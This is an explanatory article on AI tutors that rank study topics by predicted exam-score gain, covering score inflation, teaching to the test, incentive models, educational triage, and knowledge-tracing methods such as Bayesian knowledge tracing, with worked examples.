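# AI tutors that optimise for test scores, and whether students learn

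## AI tutors, test scores and the subject a test samples

An AI tutor is a program that teaches one student at a time and adapts its questions and explanations to that student's answers. Some AI tutors prepare students for a particular exam. Because study hours are limited and the exam covers many topics, the tutor assigns each hour to the topic with the highest predicted gain in points. Companies have sold such tutors for English-language tests and for the SAT, an admissions test for American universities. A student with three weeks left and a minimum score to reach has good reason to want one. But exam points are less closely related to knowledge of the subject than they appear, so a higher score may not mean that the student knows more of it.

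### A test is a sample

Even an exam of two hundred questions covers only a small part of what an examiner could ask. A test's domain is the whole body of knowledge and skill that the test samples and that people take its score to describe, such as eighth-grade mathematics or everyday English. A score is evidence about the domain only as long as the questions on the test represent the thousands that the examiner left out.

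In *Measuring Up*, an introduction to educational testing, Koretz (2008) describes a magazine publisher who wants to hire interns with strong vocabularies. The applicants know too many words to test them all, so the publisher picks 40. A word that no applicant knows, such as "siliculose", or that every applicant knows, such as "bath", would not help the publisher choose between them, so the test needs words of middling difficulty, such as "feckless". Replacing "feckless" with the equally hard "parsimonious" would slightly change a few applicants' scores, but not the average over a large group. Forty carefully chosen words give a reasonable estimate of which applicants have larger vocabularies.

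Koretz then supposes that somebody teaches every applicant the 40 words on the way to the test. Scores rise sharply, and the publisher can no longer tell whose vocabulary is larger, even though the test has no flaw and the applicants really do know the words. Suppose the 40 words represent 10,000 of similar difficulty, and one applicant already knew half of the 10,000. She would have scored about 20 without the lesson, but she scores 40 with it. A score of 40 would ordinarily suggest that she knows nearly all 10,000 words, but the lesson taught her only about 20 new ones. This is score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in knowledge of the domain.

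In Education Week (2008), Koretz compared a test to a political poll. A campaign that won over only the people polled would improve its poll numbers without changing the election result, so nobody campaigns that way. But when a job or university place depends on an exam score, students and teachers have a strong incentive to concentrate on what the test samples and neglect the rest of the subject.

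This is usually called teaching to the test, which means fitting instruction to the content and format of a particular test rather than to the domain. A teacher who drops essay writing because the exam is multiple choice is teaching to the test. Koretz considers some of it legitimate. If a test shows that a class is weak on proportions, the teacher should spend more time on them, and finding such weaknesses is one reason to test. Koretz calls shifting time and effort towards a test's content "reallocation" and distinguishes it from "coaching", which drills small details of the test itself, such as how to eliminate wrong multiple-choice answers. Students who gain from reallocation do know the tested material, even if they know little else, whereas coaching can produce scores that overstate their knowledge of even that material.

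An AI tutor that divides up study hours reallocates time, because every hour it adds to one topic comes out of another. Koretz's account implies that one should judge the tutor by which topics lose time as well as which gain it. Nothing is lost if the neglected topic matters little to the subject or the student has already learned it, but if the topic matters a great deal and the student has not learned it, the score will overstate what the student knows.

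Schools have optimised for test scores for decades without AI. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a handbook chapter on American schools, conclude that holding schools to account for test results often raises average achievement. They also list score inflation and a narrowed curriculum among the well-documented side effects, and advise checking gains on state tests against exams with lower stakes. The gap between the two can be large. Tes reports that maths scores in one school district fell by half an academic year as soon as the district changed tests.

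### The loop of a score-optimising tutor

A tutor that optimises for the score repeats five steps.

1. It diagnoses the student with a short set of questions drawn from across the exam.
2. It estimates from the answers what the student knows, and predicts the score the student would get today. Researchers call the estimating knowledge tracing. For each skill it yields a mastery estimate, the current probability that the student has learned that skill.
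3. It ranks the topics by the number of points that one more hour on each would probably add.
4. It assigns practice from the top of the ranking.
5. It updates its estimates with the new answers and returns to the second step.

The quantity in the third step is the marginal score return, the exam points a student can expect to gain from one more hour on a topic. If a student's next hour would add 4 points on linear equations, 3 on percentages and 1 on the geometry of circles, the tutor assigns equations. She then knows more about equations, so a second hour on them might add only 2 points, and the tutor would assign percentages next. The return therefore depends on both the student and the exam, and it is low if she has already mastered the topic or the exam hardly tests it.

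### Santa, a tutor for the TOEIC

Santa, an app from the South Korean company Riiid, is a well-documented commercial example. It began as preparation for the TOEIC Listening and Reading Test, an English exam for non-native speakers. SoftBank, an investor in Riiid, says the TOEIC measures the everyday English of people working internationally and that the score counts heavily in applications to prestigious companies. The exam has 100 listening and 100 reading questions and a maximum score of 990.

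Riiid's researchers described the app, Santa, in two papers. *Creating A Neural Pedagogical Agent by Jointly Learning to Review and Assess* (Lee, Fabbri and colleagues, 2019) reports that Santa held about 10,000 practice problems, fifty times as many as one sitting of the exam, and that 20 experts had tagged the material by topic. A newcomer answered six diagnostic problems. The software picked each one in real time to make the score prediction as accurate as possible, so two newcomers usually saw different sets. In the version described in *Prescribing Deep Attentive Score Prediction Attracts Improved Student Engagement* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2020), the diagnostic had seven to eleven problems, and a predicted score in the corner of the screen changed after every answer.

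Software that predicts exam scores has to be trained on real ones, which students earn outside the app. Riiid offered users a reward for reporting their scores and collected 2,594 reports in six months. The researchers tested two prediction models on users whose scores they had held back from training. The newer model missed the true score by about 50 points on average, and the older one by about 79. A student with a predicted score of 700 from the newer model could plausibly score 650 or 750.

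Santa then estimated the student's chance of correctly answering each problem in the bank, discarded the ones the student would probably get right, and recommended problems from the rest using rules that experts had written. This only roughly approximates the third step of the loop, because the published procedure doesn't calculate points per hour. Riiid described its aim in stronger terms. In a sponsored interview, AI Business' *A startup from South Korea wants to change the way students approach testing* (2020), the company's AI tech lead, YD Choi, said that the tutor picks the questions and lectures that maximise the student's probability of reaching a target score.

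Riiid told AI Business that its app's users gained an average of 124 points after 20 hours of use, or about 6 points an hour. A later App Store listing advertised an average gain of 165 points for 20 minutes a day over a month, which is more than 16 points an hour. Neither figure shows what the same people would have gained from a prep book or from retaking the exam. In a controlled experiment in 2020, Lee and colleagues gave 17,019 users more accurate score predictions and 50,451 users less accurate ones over about five weeks. Users with the more accurate predictions answered more questions after the diagnostic (22.7 against 20.0 on average) and were more likely to buy full access (2.73% against 2.37%). The experiment measured engagement and sales, so it doesn't show whether users' English, or even their TOEIC scores, improved.

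### Tutors that allocate and tutors that explain

Many people now think of an AI tutor as a chatbot, which explains, gives hints and answers questions about whatever the student is working on. An allocating tutor decides what the student should work on next, and could in principle do so without explaining anything. The LearnLM team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested a chatbot tutor with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Their model, LearnLM, drafted chat messages to students on Eedi, a mathematics platform. Human tutors checked every draft and approved 76.4% of them with at most a character or two changed.

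Products now combine the two. Riiid, now called Socra AI, has licensed official material for the TOEFL, another English exam, from its maker, ETS, according to TOEFL Resources' *Socra partners with ETS on TOEFL app*. The App Store listing for the company's *Santa* app advertises a 15-minute level test, a predicted score and a study plan in which "every minute goes to what moves your score". The app also includes Lumi, a chatbot that explains questions and tells students what is holding their score back.

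*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial in Taipei that measured the effect of adjusting problem difficulty for each student, separately from the effect of the chatbot. The researchers ran a five-month Python course in ten high schools and analysed results from 770 students, who all had the same course material and chatbot. They randomly assigned half the students to a fixed sequence of practice problems and half to an algorithm that chose the difficulty of each next problem from the student's earlier work, including conversations with the chatbot. On a final written exam, taken in person without AI, the students assigned to the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher.

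A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely students' scores spread around the average, and researchers use it to compare effects across different tests. In an example from a National Academies Press glossary, two groups average 50 and 54 points, each with an SD of 10, so they differ by 0.4 SD. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of 0.15 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to above about 56% of it. That is a useful gain for a change that needed no extra teaching time. But Chung and colleagues' algorithm adjusted difficulty within course modules that every student had to complete in order. It could not drop modules that carried little weight in the exam, so the result is evidence for matching problems to the student but provides little evidence about cutting topics to suit a test.

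### What a higher score can leave out

Three more terms describe learning that a score on exam day may miss. A foundational gap is a skill from earlier schooling that the student never learned or has lost, and without which later skills are slow or impossible to learn. A fifteen-year-old who starts algebra unable to add fractions has such a gap. The algebra exam may not test adding fractions, but the gap will slow her down whenever an equation contains them.

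Retention is what a student can still do after a delay, without further practice. A student who solves quadratic equations in an exam but cannot begin one six weeks later earned the points without retaining the skill. Transfer is applying what was learned to problems that differ from those practised. For example, a student who practised percentages on shop discounts transfers the skill when she works out the interest on a loan. An exam whose questions closely resemble the practice set does not test transfer.

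The tutor puts a topic at the bottom of its ranking when another hour on it would add almost nothing to the student's predicted score. This can happen because she already knows the topic, because the exam does not ask about it, or because she lacks a prerequisite and would make no progress in an hour. Skipping a topic she knows frees the hour for something better, but skipping one the exam omits narrows what she learns, and skipping one she is not ready for leaves her as stuck as before. The same calculation can therefore remove wasted study or remove everything the exam does not ask about, and the predicted score may rise in either case. Anyone who builds, buys or judges such a tutor needs a way to tell which has happened.

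Santa illustrates both possibilities. Skipping problems that a learner would almost certainly get right saves time with little loss. But the TOEIC Listening and Reading Test doesn't require anyone to speak or write. A tutor designed only to raise scores on this test would assign conversation practice only so far as it improved listening, even though conversation is plainly part of everyday English in an international workplace. The TOEFL does score speaking and writing, and the TOEFL version of Santa has users practise both.

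## Choosing what the tutor should maximise

A tutor can rank topics only after somebody has decided what it should maximise, usually the exam score, knowledge of the domain or the chance of passing. Often the choice does not affect what a student should study next. A student who cannot solve linear equations, and whose algebra exam is full of them, should study them under any of these targets. The choice matters when she is safely above the pass mark, or when the exam leaves out something she will need later.

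Most parents and teachers would probably want a tutor to maximise knowledge of the subject. That is also the hardest target to build into software, because nobody can observe knowledge directly. An exam score is a number, so a company can collect thousands of them and check its predictions. This convenience explains why so many companies design their tutors to maximise scores, but it is a poor reason to do so.

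### When the score is worth having for itself

Some students need the score itself. An engineer who needs a minimum English score for a visa can get the visa by reaching it, however good or bad her English is. Points above the minimum don't help her, so the right target is a pass, and a tutor that keeps trying to raise her score after that wastes her time. But an applicant to a competitive university doesn't know in advance where the cut-off will fall, so every extra point improves her chances a little.

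The choice is harder when the exam leads to a professional licence. A new nurse values her result because it lets her work, but her patients value it as evidence that she can nurse. If the tutor raises her score without improving her knowledge, she benefits at her patients' expense.

A school's yearly test usually has little direct value for the child who takes it. Parents, teachers and officials use it to find out how much mathematics she knows, and an inflated result may mean she misses extra help she would otherwise have received. Maximising the score on a diagnostic test is self-defeating, because a student coached on the questions that decide her course placement will end up in a course that is too hard for her. A school choosing a tutor can sort its exams by who would be worse off if scores rose without any gain in knowledge.

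### The case for maximising points

The argument for maximising test scores is strongest where one exam decides a young person's future. Derek Li Haoyang, the founder of the Chinese tutoring company Squirrel AI, makes this argument for China. According to CompassList's company profile, *Squirrel AI*, China's university entrance exam, the Gaokao, is the main aim of schooling for most students and sometimes the only one. Students traditionally prepare by working through enormous numbers of exercises. Li compares this to chemotherapy and his own product to "targeted therapy".

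The targeting depends on dividing the curriculum into very small parts. Squirrel AI's teachers split junior high school mathematics into about 30,000 "knowledge points" and tagged each one with, among other things, its importance in school tests. In Li's example, from English, a teacher might notice that a student struggles with articles, whereas the software can find that she has trouble with the ninth and twelfth of 13 uses of the definite article. When time is short, the system can also drop knowledge points by weighing their importance against the time she would need to master them, which is close to ranking them by how much each would raise her score for the time spent.

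As evidence, Squirrel AI offers a two-day contest from 2018 in which its software and human teachers taught mathematics to thousands of junior high students. Test scores rose by 5.4 points with the software and by 0.7 with the teachers. But a test at the end of the second day cannot measure what the students remembered a month later. CompassList also notes that critics say Squirrel AI overlooks skill-building, and that the company is open about its focus on standardised tests.

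Li's argument doesn't depend on that contest, though. A Chinese teenager will sit the Gaokao whatever her tutor maximises. If the tutor isn't designed to raise her exam score, she will probably go back to mass drilling, which has the same aim and takes longer. Targeted study might at least leave her time for sleep or a subject she likes.

Competition is just as harsh in India, where about 2.4 million candidates take the NEET exam for roughly 100,000 medical school places, according to Bose and Thomas (2026) in *LearnOpt*. They explicitly treat preparation as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the goal is to maximise the expected score given the time left and what the student already knows. In their view, a student who spreads her hours evenly over the syllabus wastes many of them, because the exam does not sample the syllabus evenly.

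The number of places has since grown. Hindustan Times' *NEET UG Counselling 2026* (2026) reports 136,939 seats for 2026–27 on the MBBS, the main medical degree. In 2026 the authorities cancelled the May exam after allegations of a leak, and 1,999,895 candidates sat the replacement in June, according to The Pioneer's *Over 2.7 lakh candidates skip NEET re-test, highest absentee count ever* (2026). About 1.12 million qualified, or roughly eight for each MBBS seat, although some will enter dentistry or other courses. A tutor built to maximise the chance of qualifying would therefore stop far too early for most aspiring doctors.

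### When everyone's score goes up

A good argument against maximising points is that the number of medical school seats is fixed. If a tutor added 40 points to every NEET candidate's score, the cut-off would rise by 40 points and the same people would become doctors. If only half the candidates could afford the tutor, some seats would move from those without it to those with it, but the total would stay the same. Each family has a sound reason to pay, but families as a group gain nothing unless the candidates also learn something useful.

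When students' scores rise, how much they have learned depends on how they gained the extra points. Bose and Thomas used a language model to sort 1,496 NEET questions from 2016 to 2024 by the kind of thinking they required. Questions that ask the candidate to spot a false statement or eliminate options made up about 20–29% of the exam before a syllabus cut in 2023 and about 31–35% afterwards. Bose and Thomas suggest giving that format extra practice. A candidate who follows this advice may gain points by getting quicker at the format, but her advantage will last only until her rivals do the same. Any genetics she learns while practising will still be useful in medical school, even if her rivals learn it too.

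Li's promise of a lighter workload has the same weakness. If targeted study saves every student an hour a day, a student can keep that hour only if her competitors don't spend theirs on more preparation. In a close contest many of them will study more, and everyone ends up working as long as before to meet a higher cut-off.

None of this gives an individual candidate a reason to refuse the tutor, since she may lose her seat if she alone gives it up. The argument matters more to a ministry or school system that is thinking of buying a tutor for everybody, because it would be paying for gains that cancel out. The argument doesn't apply where places are unlimited. For example, one person who reaches the minimum English score for a visa doesn't normally push anybody else below it.

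### Rewarding one task among several

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models what happens when an employer can measure and reward only some of a worker's tasks. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

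The model shows when the opponents are right. Suppose a teacher divides her attention between tested skills, *t*₁, and untested ones, *t*₂, and that the effort costs her *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), so an extra hour tires her equally whichever she teaches. The school pays her *α*₁ for each unit of attention to tested skills and *α*₂ for each unit to untested ones. She will teach some of both only if *α*₁ = *α*₂. If the school cannot measure the untested skills, *α*₂ is zero, and any bonus for test scores leads her to put all her effort into the tested skills. If the school pays no bonus, she has no financial reason to favour either and can divide her time as the school asks.

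This is how Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the other activities competing for the same attention become harder to measure.

The result holds only if the tasks draw on the same pool of time, the unmeasured task matters a great deal, and the teacher is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. A bonus does less damage when practising the tested skill also builds the untested one, as practising reading comprehension may build general knowledge.

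An AI tutor meets the condition about shared time, because every hour of exam practice is an hour the student can't spend on other material. A conscientious teacher on a fixed salary will teach without a bonus, but the tutor has no equivalent, because a ranking algorithm can't rank anything without an objective. The builder can add some measure of the neglected material to the objective, or use one of two other remedies that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe for human workers.

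A school can restrict the activity that crowds out other learning, for instance by capping the hours that the tutor controls. It can also divide the job, giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure and another the tasks that are hard to measure. For example, the tutor could handle practice in factorising quadratics, while a teacher handles proofs and open-ended problems. This division works only if the school also protects the teacher's hours, because the same student has to do both kinds of work and gets tired.

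A related problem is how much students should know about a test in advance. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares it to catching speeding drivers. If police can watch only a few stretches of road and announce which ones, drivers will slow down only there. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers may slow down everywhere. But if the chance of a fine is too small to worry about, drivers won't slow down at all, and the police would have done better to announce the locations.

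The same reasoning applies to an exam that covers 2 topics out of 10. Suppose knowing a tested topic is worth 10 to a student, in the same units as her effort. If she doesn't know which topics will be tested, each has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so knowing it is worth 2 to her on average.

- A student who finds learning easy, at a cost of 1 per topic, will learn all 10 if the topics are secret and only 2 if the examiner announces them.
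- A student who finds it hard, at a cost of 5 per topic, will learn nothing if the topics are secret and 2 if the examiner announces them.

In Lazear's model, a predictable test helps students who would otherwise give up but narrows the learning of those who would otherwise study everything. A tutor that forecasts an exam from past papers could have both effects, because it makes the exam more predictable for its users even if the examiner announces nothing. Bose and Thomas found that the mix of question types in NEET barely changed from 2016 to 2021, a regularity such a tutor can exploit. Lazear's model leaves out students who study biology because they like it, and the forecast may do them little harm.

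### Averages, pass marks and the students in between

The choice of target affects how a tutor divides a student's hours between topics. It can also affect which students get help, when a school uses the tutor's predictions to decide who gets scarce computer time, paid licences or a teacher's attention.

In a hypothetical school, three students have predicted scores of 30, 58 and 85 on an exam with a pass mark of 60. The school has six hours of extra tutoring to give them. Each hour would add 3 points to the lowest score, 2 to the middle one and 1 to the highest, and actual scores vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the school wanted the highest average, it would give all six hours to the first student, who gains most per hour, but if it wanted the most passes, it would give them all to the second.

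| | Before | Six hours used to raise the average | Six hours used to raise passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 30 | 48 | 30 |
| Second student | 58 | 58 | 70 |
| Third student | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Average score | 57.7 | 63.7 | 61.7 |
| Expected number of passes | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.98 |

Under the pass-rate target, the first student's 18-point gain is worth almost nothing, because at 48 she would still almost certainly fail. The second student's chance of passing rises from about 34% to about 98%. The third student gets no help under either target.

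Maximising the average favours whoever gains fastest, who may not be the weakest student. If the first student lacked the prerequisites for the course and gained only 1 point an hour, maximising the average would also mean giving the hours to the second student. A pass-rate target can sometimes favour the weakest. With a pass mark of 40, the other two would be safe already, so all six hours would go to the first student and give her about a 95% chance of passing.

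The same arithmetic applies to a student who is sitting three exams and wants to pass as many as she can, and to Riiid's stated aim of maximising the chance that a learner reaches a target score. If the learner sets the target far above her present level, almost no single hour of study will change her chances, so the software has little basis for ranking her topics.

Teachers were choosing which pupils to help based on school ratings long before they had software to do it. In *Below the bubble*, Booher-Jennings (2005) studied how one urban elementary school in Texas responded to the state's system for rating schools by test results. Teachers diverted resources to "bubble kids", the pupils they thought were close to passing, and to pupils whose scores counted towards the school's rating. They also tried to keep low scorers out of the rating by referring them for special education. Booher-Jennings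 calls these practices "educational triage".

Benton's *TAKS push not so equal*, a newspaper column about the study, describes how the teachers sorted third-grade pupils, most of them about eight years old, into three groups. They based the groups on an autumn practice version of the state test, on which pupils generally needed 65 to 70% to pass. Those just below the pass mark got sessions with the reading specialist, small-group teaching, and tutoring after school and on Saturdays. Even the librarians and the PE teacher gave them extra reading time. One teacher said of a pupil who had scored 25%, "there's really no hope for her".

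Booher-Jennings later quoted a consultant who told teachers to colour their pupils green, yellow or red according to their chances of passing, and to concentrate on the yellow ones: "They'll give you the biggest return on your investment." The consultant was ranking pupils by marginal return, as a tutor that maximises test scores might rank topics.

A close study of one school can show how triage works, but not how common it is or how it affects scores. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) looked for its effects across the Chicago public schools. Chicago introduced its own accountability reforms in 1996, and in 2002 the federal No Child Left Behind Act began to judge schools by the proportion of pupils who reached a set standard. They compared fifth-graders tested after each reform with earlier fifth-graders who had similar third-grade scores. After both reforms, reading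 and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. A pass-rate target would produce this pattern if the weakest pupils were too far below the standard to reach it.

In *Accountability Incentives*, published in Education Next, Springer found a different pattern in a western American state. He analysed three years of autumn and spring mathematics results from a database of 300,000 pupils. Teachers received a forecast of each pupil's spring result within days of the autumn test, so they could have focused on pupils likely to finish near the pass mark. But in schools that had missed their targets the year before, the weakest pupils gained about 0.20 SD, roughly twice as much as those just below the pass mark. The strongest pupils in those schools did not lose ground. Springer cautions that the state was unusually white and rural, with small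 schools, and that his data could not show whether teachers had neglected untested subjects.

The height of the pass mark may explain some of the disagreement. Jennings and Sohn (2014), in *Measure for Measure*, found that teachers in a large urban district focused on pupils near the standard, and that the difficulty of the standard affected whether weaker or stronger pupils gained most. An easy standard puts weak pupils near the line, as the pass mark of 40 did in the example above. But this cannot fully explain Springer's result, since the pupils furthest below the line gained more than those nearest to it. Perhaps many teachers were unwilling to neglect their weakest pupils. A school should not expect software to protect those pupils in the same way, because it will apply a pass-rate objective every time it runs.

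### Comparing students with others who started level

One response is to reward progress from any starting point. The Fordham Institute's *High Stakes for High Achievers* explains that No Child Left Behind's replacement lets American states count pupils' growth when they rate schools, which gives schools a reason to attend to pupils who would pass anyway.

Barlevy and Neal (2012), in *Pay for Percentile*, propose a more exact version for teachers' pay. At the start of the year, the authorities group each student with students elsewhere who had similar earlier results. At the end, they rank the group again, and the teacher's pay depends on how many of the others her student has overtaken. If a student who began at 30 finishes at 44 and ranks above 70% of her group, that counts as much towards her teacher's pay as the same rank earned by a student who began at 85. Because pay doesn't depend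 on a pass mark, teachers have an incentive to help every student, including those who would be far above or below one.

Because the scheme uses only ranks, the examiners can write a completely new test each time without putting old and new scores on the same scale. Teachers then have less reason to drill the format of last year's paper. Barlevy and Neal show that, under certain conditions, the scheme leads teachers to give every student the amount of effort that is best for society.

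Pay for percentile has also done well in practice. *Pay by Design* reports a randomised trial with teachers in 216 schools in western China. Teachers earned bonuses for their class's average score, for its average gain over the year, or under pay for percentile. Students did better under pay for percentile than under the simpler schemes, and the gains were spread broadly within each class.

A school could write the same rule into its contract with a tutoring company, and pay according to how far each student rises in rank among students who started at the same level. This would remove the company's incentive to concentrate on students near a pass mark, but the company would still earn nothing for teaching material that never appears on any version of the test. Each comparison group would also need many students who don't use the tutor. If everyone in a group used it, their average rank would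 stay in the middle however much they learned.

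## Estimating what a learner knows and what score they would get

A tutor first has to estimate what the student knows, whether it maximises points, passes or knowledge of the subject. It can observe only her answers, and a single answer is weak evidence. A student who knows how to solve an equation may miscopy a number, and one who doesn't may guess the right option out of four. Knowledge tracing combines many answers into an estimate of how well she has mastered each skill. With a good estimate, the tutor can avoid giving her practice she doesn't need or moving her on before she is ready.

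### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) dates from 1994. According to *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025), newer models predict answers better, but many live systems still use BKT because teachers can understand its estimates. One such system is Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in seven African countries use through WhatsApp.

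BKT treats each skill separately and supposes that a student either has learned it or has not, with nothing in between. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, set out its four parameters:

- Initial knowledge is the probability that a student has learned the skill before she first practises it in the tutor.
- Learning (*T*) is the probability that a student who hasn't learned the skill will learn it from one practice question.
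- Slip (*S*) is the probability that a student who has learned the skill answers wrongly anyway.
- Guess (*G*) is the probability that a student who hasn't learned the skill answers correctly anyway.

The builders fit these four numbers to the records of earlier students. The tutor starts each new student at the initial probability and updates it after every answer in two steps. If *L* is the current mastery estimate, the first step applies Bayes' rule to get a revised estimate, *R*:

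- After a right answer, *R* = *L*(1 − *S*) / [*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*].
- After a wrong answer, *R* = *LS* / [*LS* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *G*)].

The second step allows for the chance that she learned the skill from the question itself, so the new mastery estimate is *R* + (1 − *R*)*T*.

Suppose initial knowledge is 0.40, slip is 0.10, learning is 0.10 and guess is 0.25, the chance of picking correctly at random from four options. Out of 100 students, 40 know the skill, and 36 of them answer the first question correctly. Of the 60 who don't know it, 15 guess correctly. So 36 of the 51 right answers come from students who know the skill, which gives an estimate of 0.71, and the chance of learning raises it to 0.74. A second right answer raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. A wrong answer to the first question would have lowered the estimate from 0.40 to 0.17.

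Corbett and colleagues' tutors let a student move on once the estimate reached 0.95 for every skill in a section, and 0.95 is still the usual mastery threshold. The student in the example reaches it with three right answers in a row. The standard model leaves out forgetting, so its estimate for her would still be 0.98 after a summer without practice.

The starting value also matters. LearnOpt, Bose and Thomas's exam planner, takes it from the student's own report of her strengths and weaknesses. A student who overrated herself and started at 0.80 would pass the threshold after two right answers instead of three.

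Corbett and colleagues report an early test of the method with a tutor for the programming language Lisp. One group of 25 students completed 38 required problems and then kept practising until the tutor rated every skill as mastered, which took 29 more problems on average. In this group, 56% scored at least 90% on the tests, compared with 24% of the 21 students who did only the required problems. The comparison shows that the extra problems helped, but not how much of the benefit came from choosing them well, because the first group also practised far more.

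### Declaring mastery too early

A guess rate of 0.25 is right only if students who don't know the skill choose at random among the four options. If a student has learned to eliminate two of the options, perhaps because they have the wrong sign or units, her true guess rate is 0.50, and the same right answers are weaker evidence that she has learned the skill.

| Right answers in a row | Tutor's estimate (guess rate 0.25) | Justified estimate (guess rate 0.50) |
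|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The tutor ends a student's practice after three answers. It calculates a 2% chance that she hasn't learned the skill, but the real chance is 14%. If it had used the correct guess rate, she would have needed five right answers in a row to reach a 95% chance of having learned the skill.

Fitting the guess rate to students' records doesn't always solve the problem. Researchers often restrict the guess and slip rates to avoid implausible values. Zhang and colleagues capped both at 0.30, which rules out a guess rate of 0.50. Even at 0.30, three right answers would take this student to 0.96. *pyBKT* (2021), which presents a software library for BKT, mentions a variant that gives each question its own guess and slip rates. That helps when some questions have obviously wrong options, but it still treats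 a student who is good at eliminating them like everyone else. A builder can check the guess rate by asking some questions without options. If students who have supposedly mastered a skill do much worse on these, the tutor's guess rate is probably too low.

Students can also learn shortcuts that work only inside the tutor. Corbett and colleagues found that students who had reached mastery in the Lisp tutor averaged 83% on three tests, although the model had predicted about 90%. They rejected lost motivation as an explanation because the students who fell short had spent longer on the test than the others. They also rejected forgetting, because the gap was no larger for material the students had learned earlier.

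The researchers thought some students had learned rules that worked on the tutor's problems but failed on the test. For example, the tutor displayed a list of skills and ticked the ones a student had mastered, so she could work out which command a problem required by looking for a skill without a tick. The model overestimated most for students who knew few facts about the language (a correlation of −0.63). When the researchers added a measure of factual knowledge to the model, its average predictions for two later tests were within about a percentage point of the actual results.

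An algebra tutor from the same group had a similar flaw. Each problem asked students twice to find the height of a projectile by putting a given time into a formula. The fitted chance of learning was 0.22 for the first question and 0.94 for the second, where students could repeat what they had just done. Treating the two as one skill gave 0.44, twice the rate at which students were learning to do it unprompted.

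Builders can often spot such errors by plotting students' error rate against the number of times they have practised a skill. The curve should fall steadily, but for the projectile questions it zigzagged because students did worse at the start of each new problem. The tutor had counted writing a quadratic formula as one skill when it was two, so errors fell over three problems and then jumped on the fourth, which was the first to include a constant term.

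### Item response theory and neural networks

Item response theory, which predates AI tutors and is common in testing, places students' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. In the two-parameter version, each question has a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which measures how sharply it separates weaker students from stronger ones. A student of ability *θ* answers correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))). If her ability equals the difficulty, her chance is 50%. If it is one unit higher, her chance is 73% on a question with a discrimination of 1 and 88% on one with a discrimination of 2.

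This makes the theory useful for short diagnostic tests. A question a student will almost certainly get right reveals little about her, so an adaptive test chooses questions she has roughly an even chance of answering correctly. Lee and colleagues describe Santa's method for recommending TOEIC problems as an extension of this theory.

The basic theory treats ability as fixed, which is reasonable during a two-hour exam but not over two months of study. The additive factor model allows for learning by adding a fixed amount to the student's ability for each practice question. If each question adds 0.1, ten questions raise the chance of a right answer from 50% to 73%. Students improve gradually in this model, whereas in BKT they learn a skill all at once.

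Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT), introduced in 2015, replaced these formulas with a neural network. The network takes a student's answers in order and predicts whether she will get the next question right. It can learn connections between skills that nobody specified in advance, but it needs a lot of data, and its internal state is hard to interpret.

Many later models use attention, which weights each earlier answer by its relevance to the current question. Lee and colleagues used these weights to choose review questions for Santa. When the model predicted that a user would get a new problem wrong, the app could repeat the problem with the greatest weight among those the user had already got wrong. In one example, the two problems differed in vocabulary and sentence structure, but both required the user to choose the right part of speech.

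Progress since 2015 has been modest by the usual measure. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 neural models in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*. On about 1.35 million answers from a 2020 competition, DKT predicted 70.1% correctly and the best newer model predicted 73.1%. On a set of algebra answers, DKT reached 80.7%, and the best model tested on all the same answers reached 81.1%.

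Most of the average improvement comes from answers that were hard to predict. Jiang and colleagues sorted the answers by how uncertain a simple statistical predictor's estimates were. For about three-quarters of the competition answers, the predictor estimated the chance of a right answer at between 24% and 76%. Adding a neural network raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on these answers, but by only 0.3 points on those with the most certain estimates. A tutor benefits most from better predictions in the uncertain cases, since it has little reason to teach a student something she will almost certainly get right.

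### What accuracy on the next answer shows

A model can predict the next answer well by capturing regularities in how students answer, and still be wrong about what they understand. In the elimination example, the tutor's predicted probability that the student will get the next question right is 0.89 after three right answers. With the correct guess rate, it would be 0.84. A check of next-answer accuracy would barely distinguish the two, even though the tutor's estimate of the chance that she hasn't learned the skill is a sixth of what it should be.

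Researchers usually train a model on some of a platform's students and measure its accuracy on the rest. As *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) points out, this shows only that the model works for new students from the same cohort, platform and period. A school that wants to use the model with a different curriculum needs to test it again.

A tutor's probabilities also need to be well calibrated. If it gives many questions a 70% chance of a right answer, students should get about 70% of them right. On one dataset, the same paper found average calibration errors from 0.06 to 2.4 percentage points. These errors are small, but a model can rank questions well and still be poorly calibrated, so a buyer should ask about both ranking and calibration.

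BKT estimates the chance that a student knows a skill, while the neural models estimate the chance that she will answer the next question correctly, so a mastery threshold set for one may not suit the other. With a slip rate of 0.10, even a student who certainly knows the skill has only a 0.90 chance of answering correctly. If a tutor switched from BKT to a well-calibrated neural model and kept its mastery threshold of 0.95, it might never let her move on.

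Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, applied the same mastery thresholds to six models and counted how often students would have moved on from a skill. On mathematics practice from American middle schools, a threshold of 0.80 would have let students move on in 88.9% of cases with BKT and 11.3% with DKT. On practice data from Santa, the figures were 57.3% with BKT and less than 1% with DKT.

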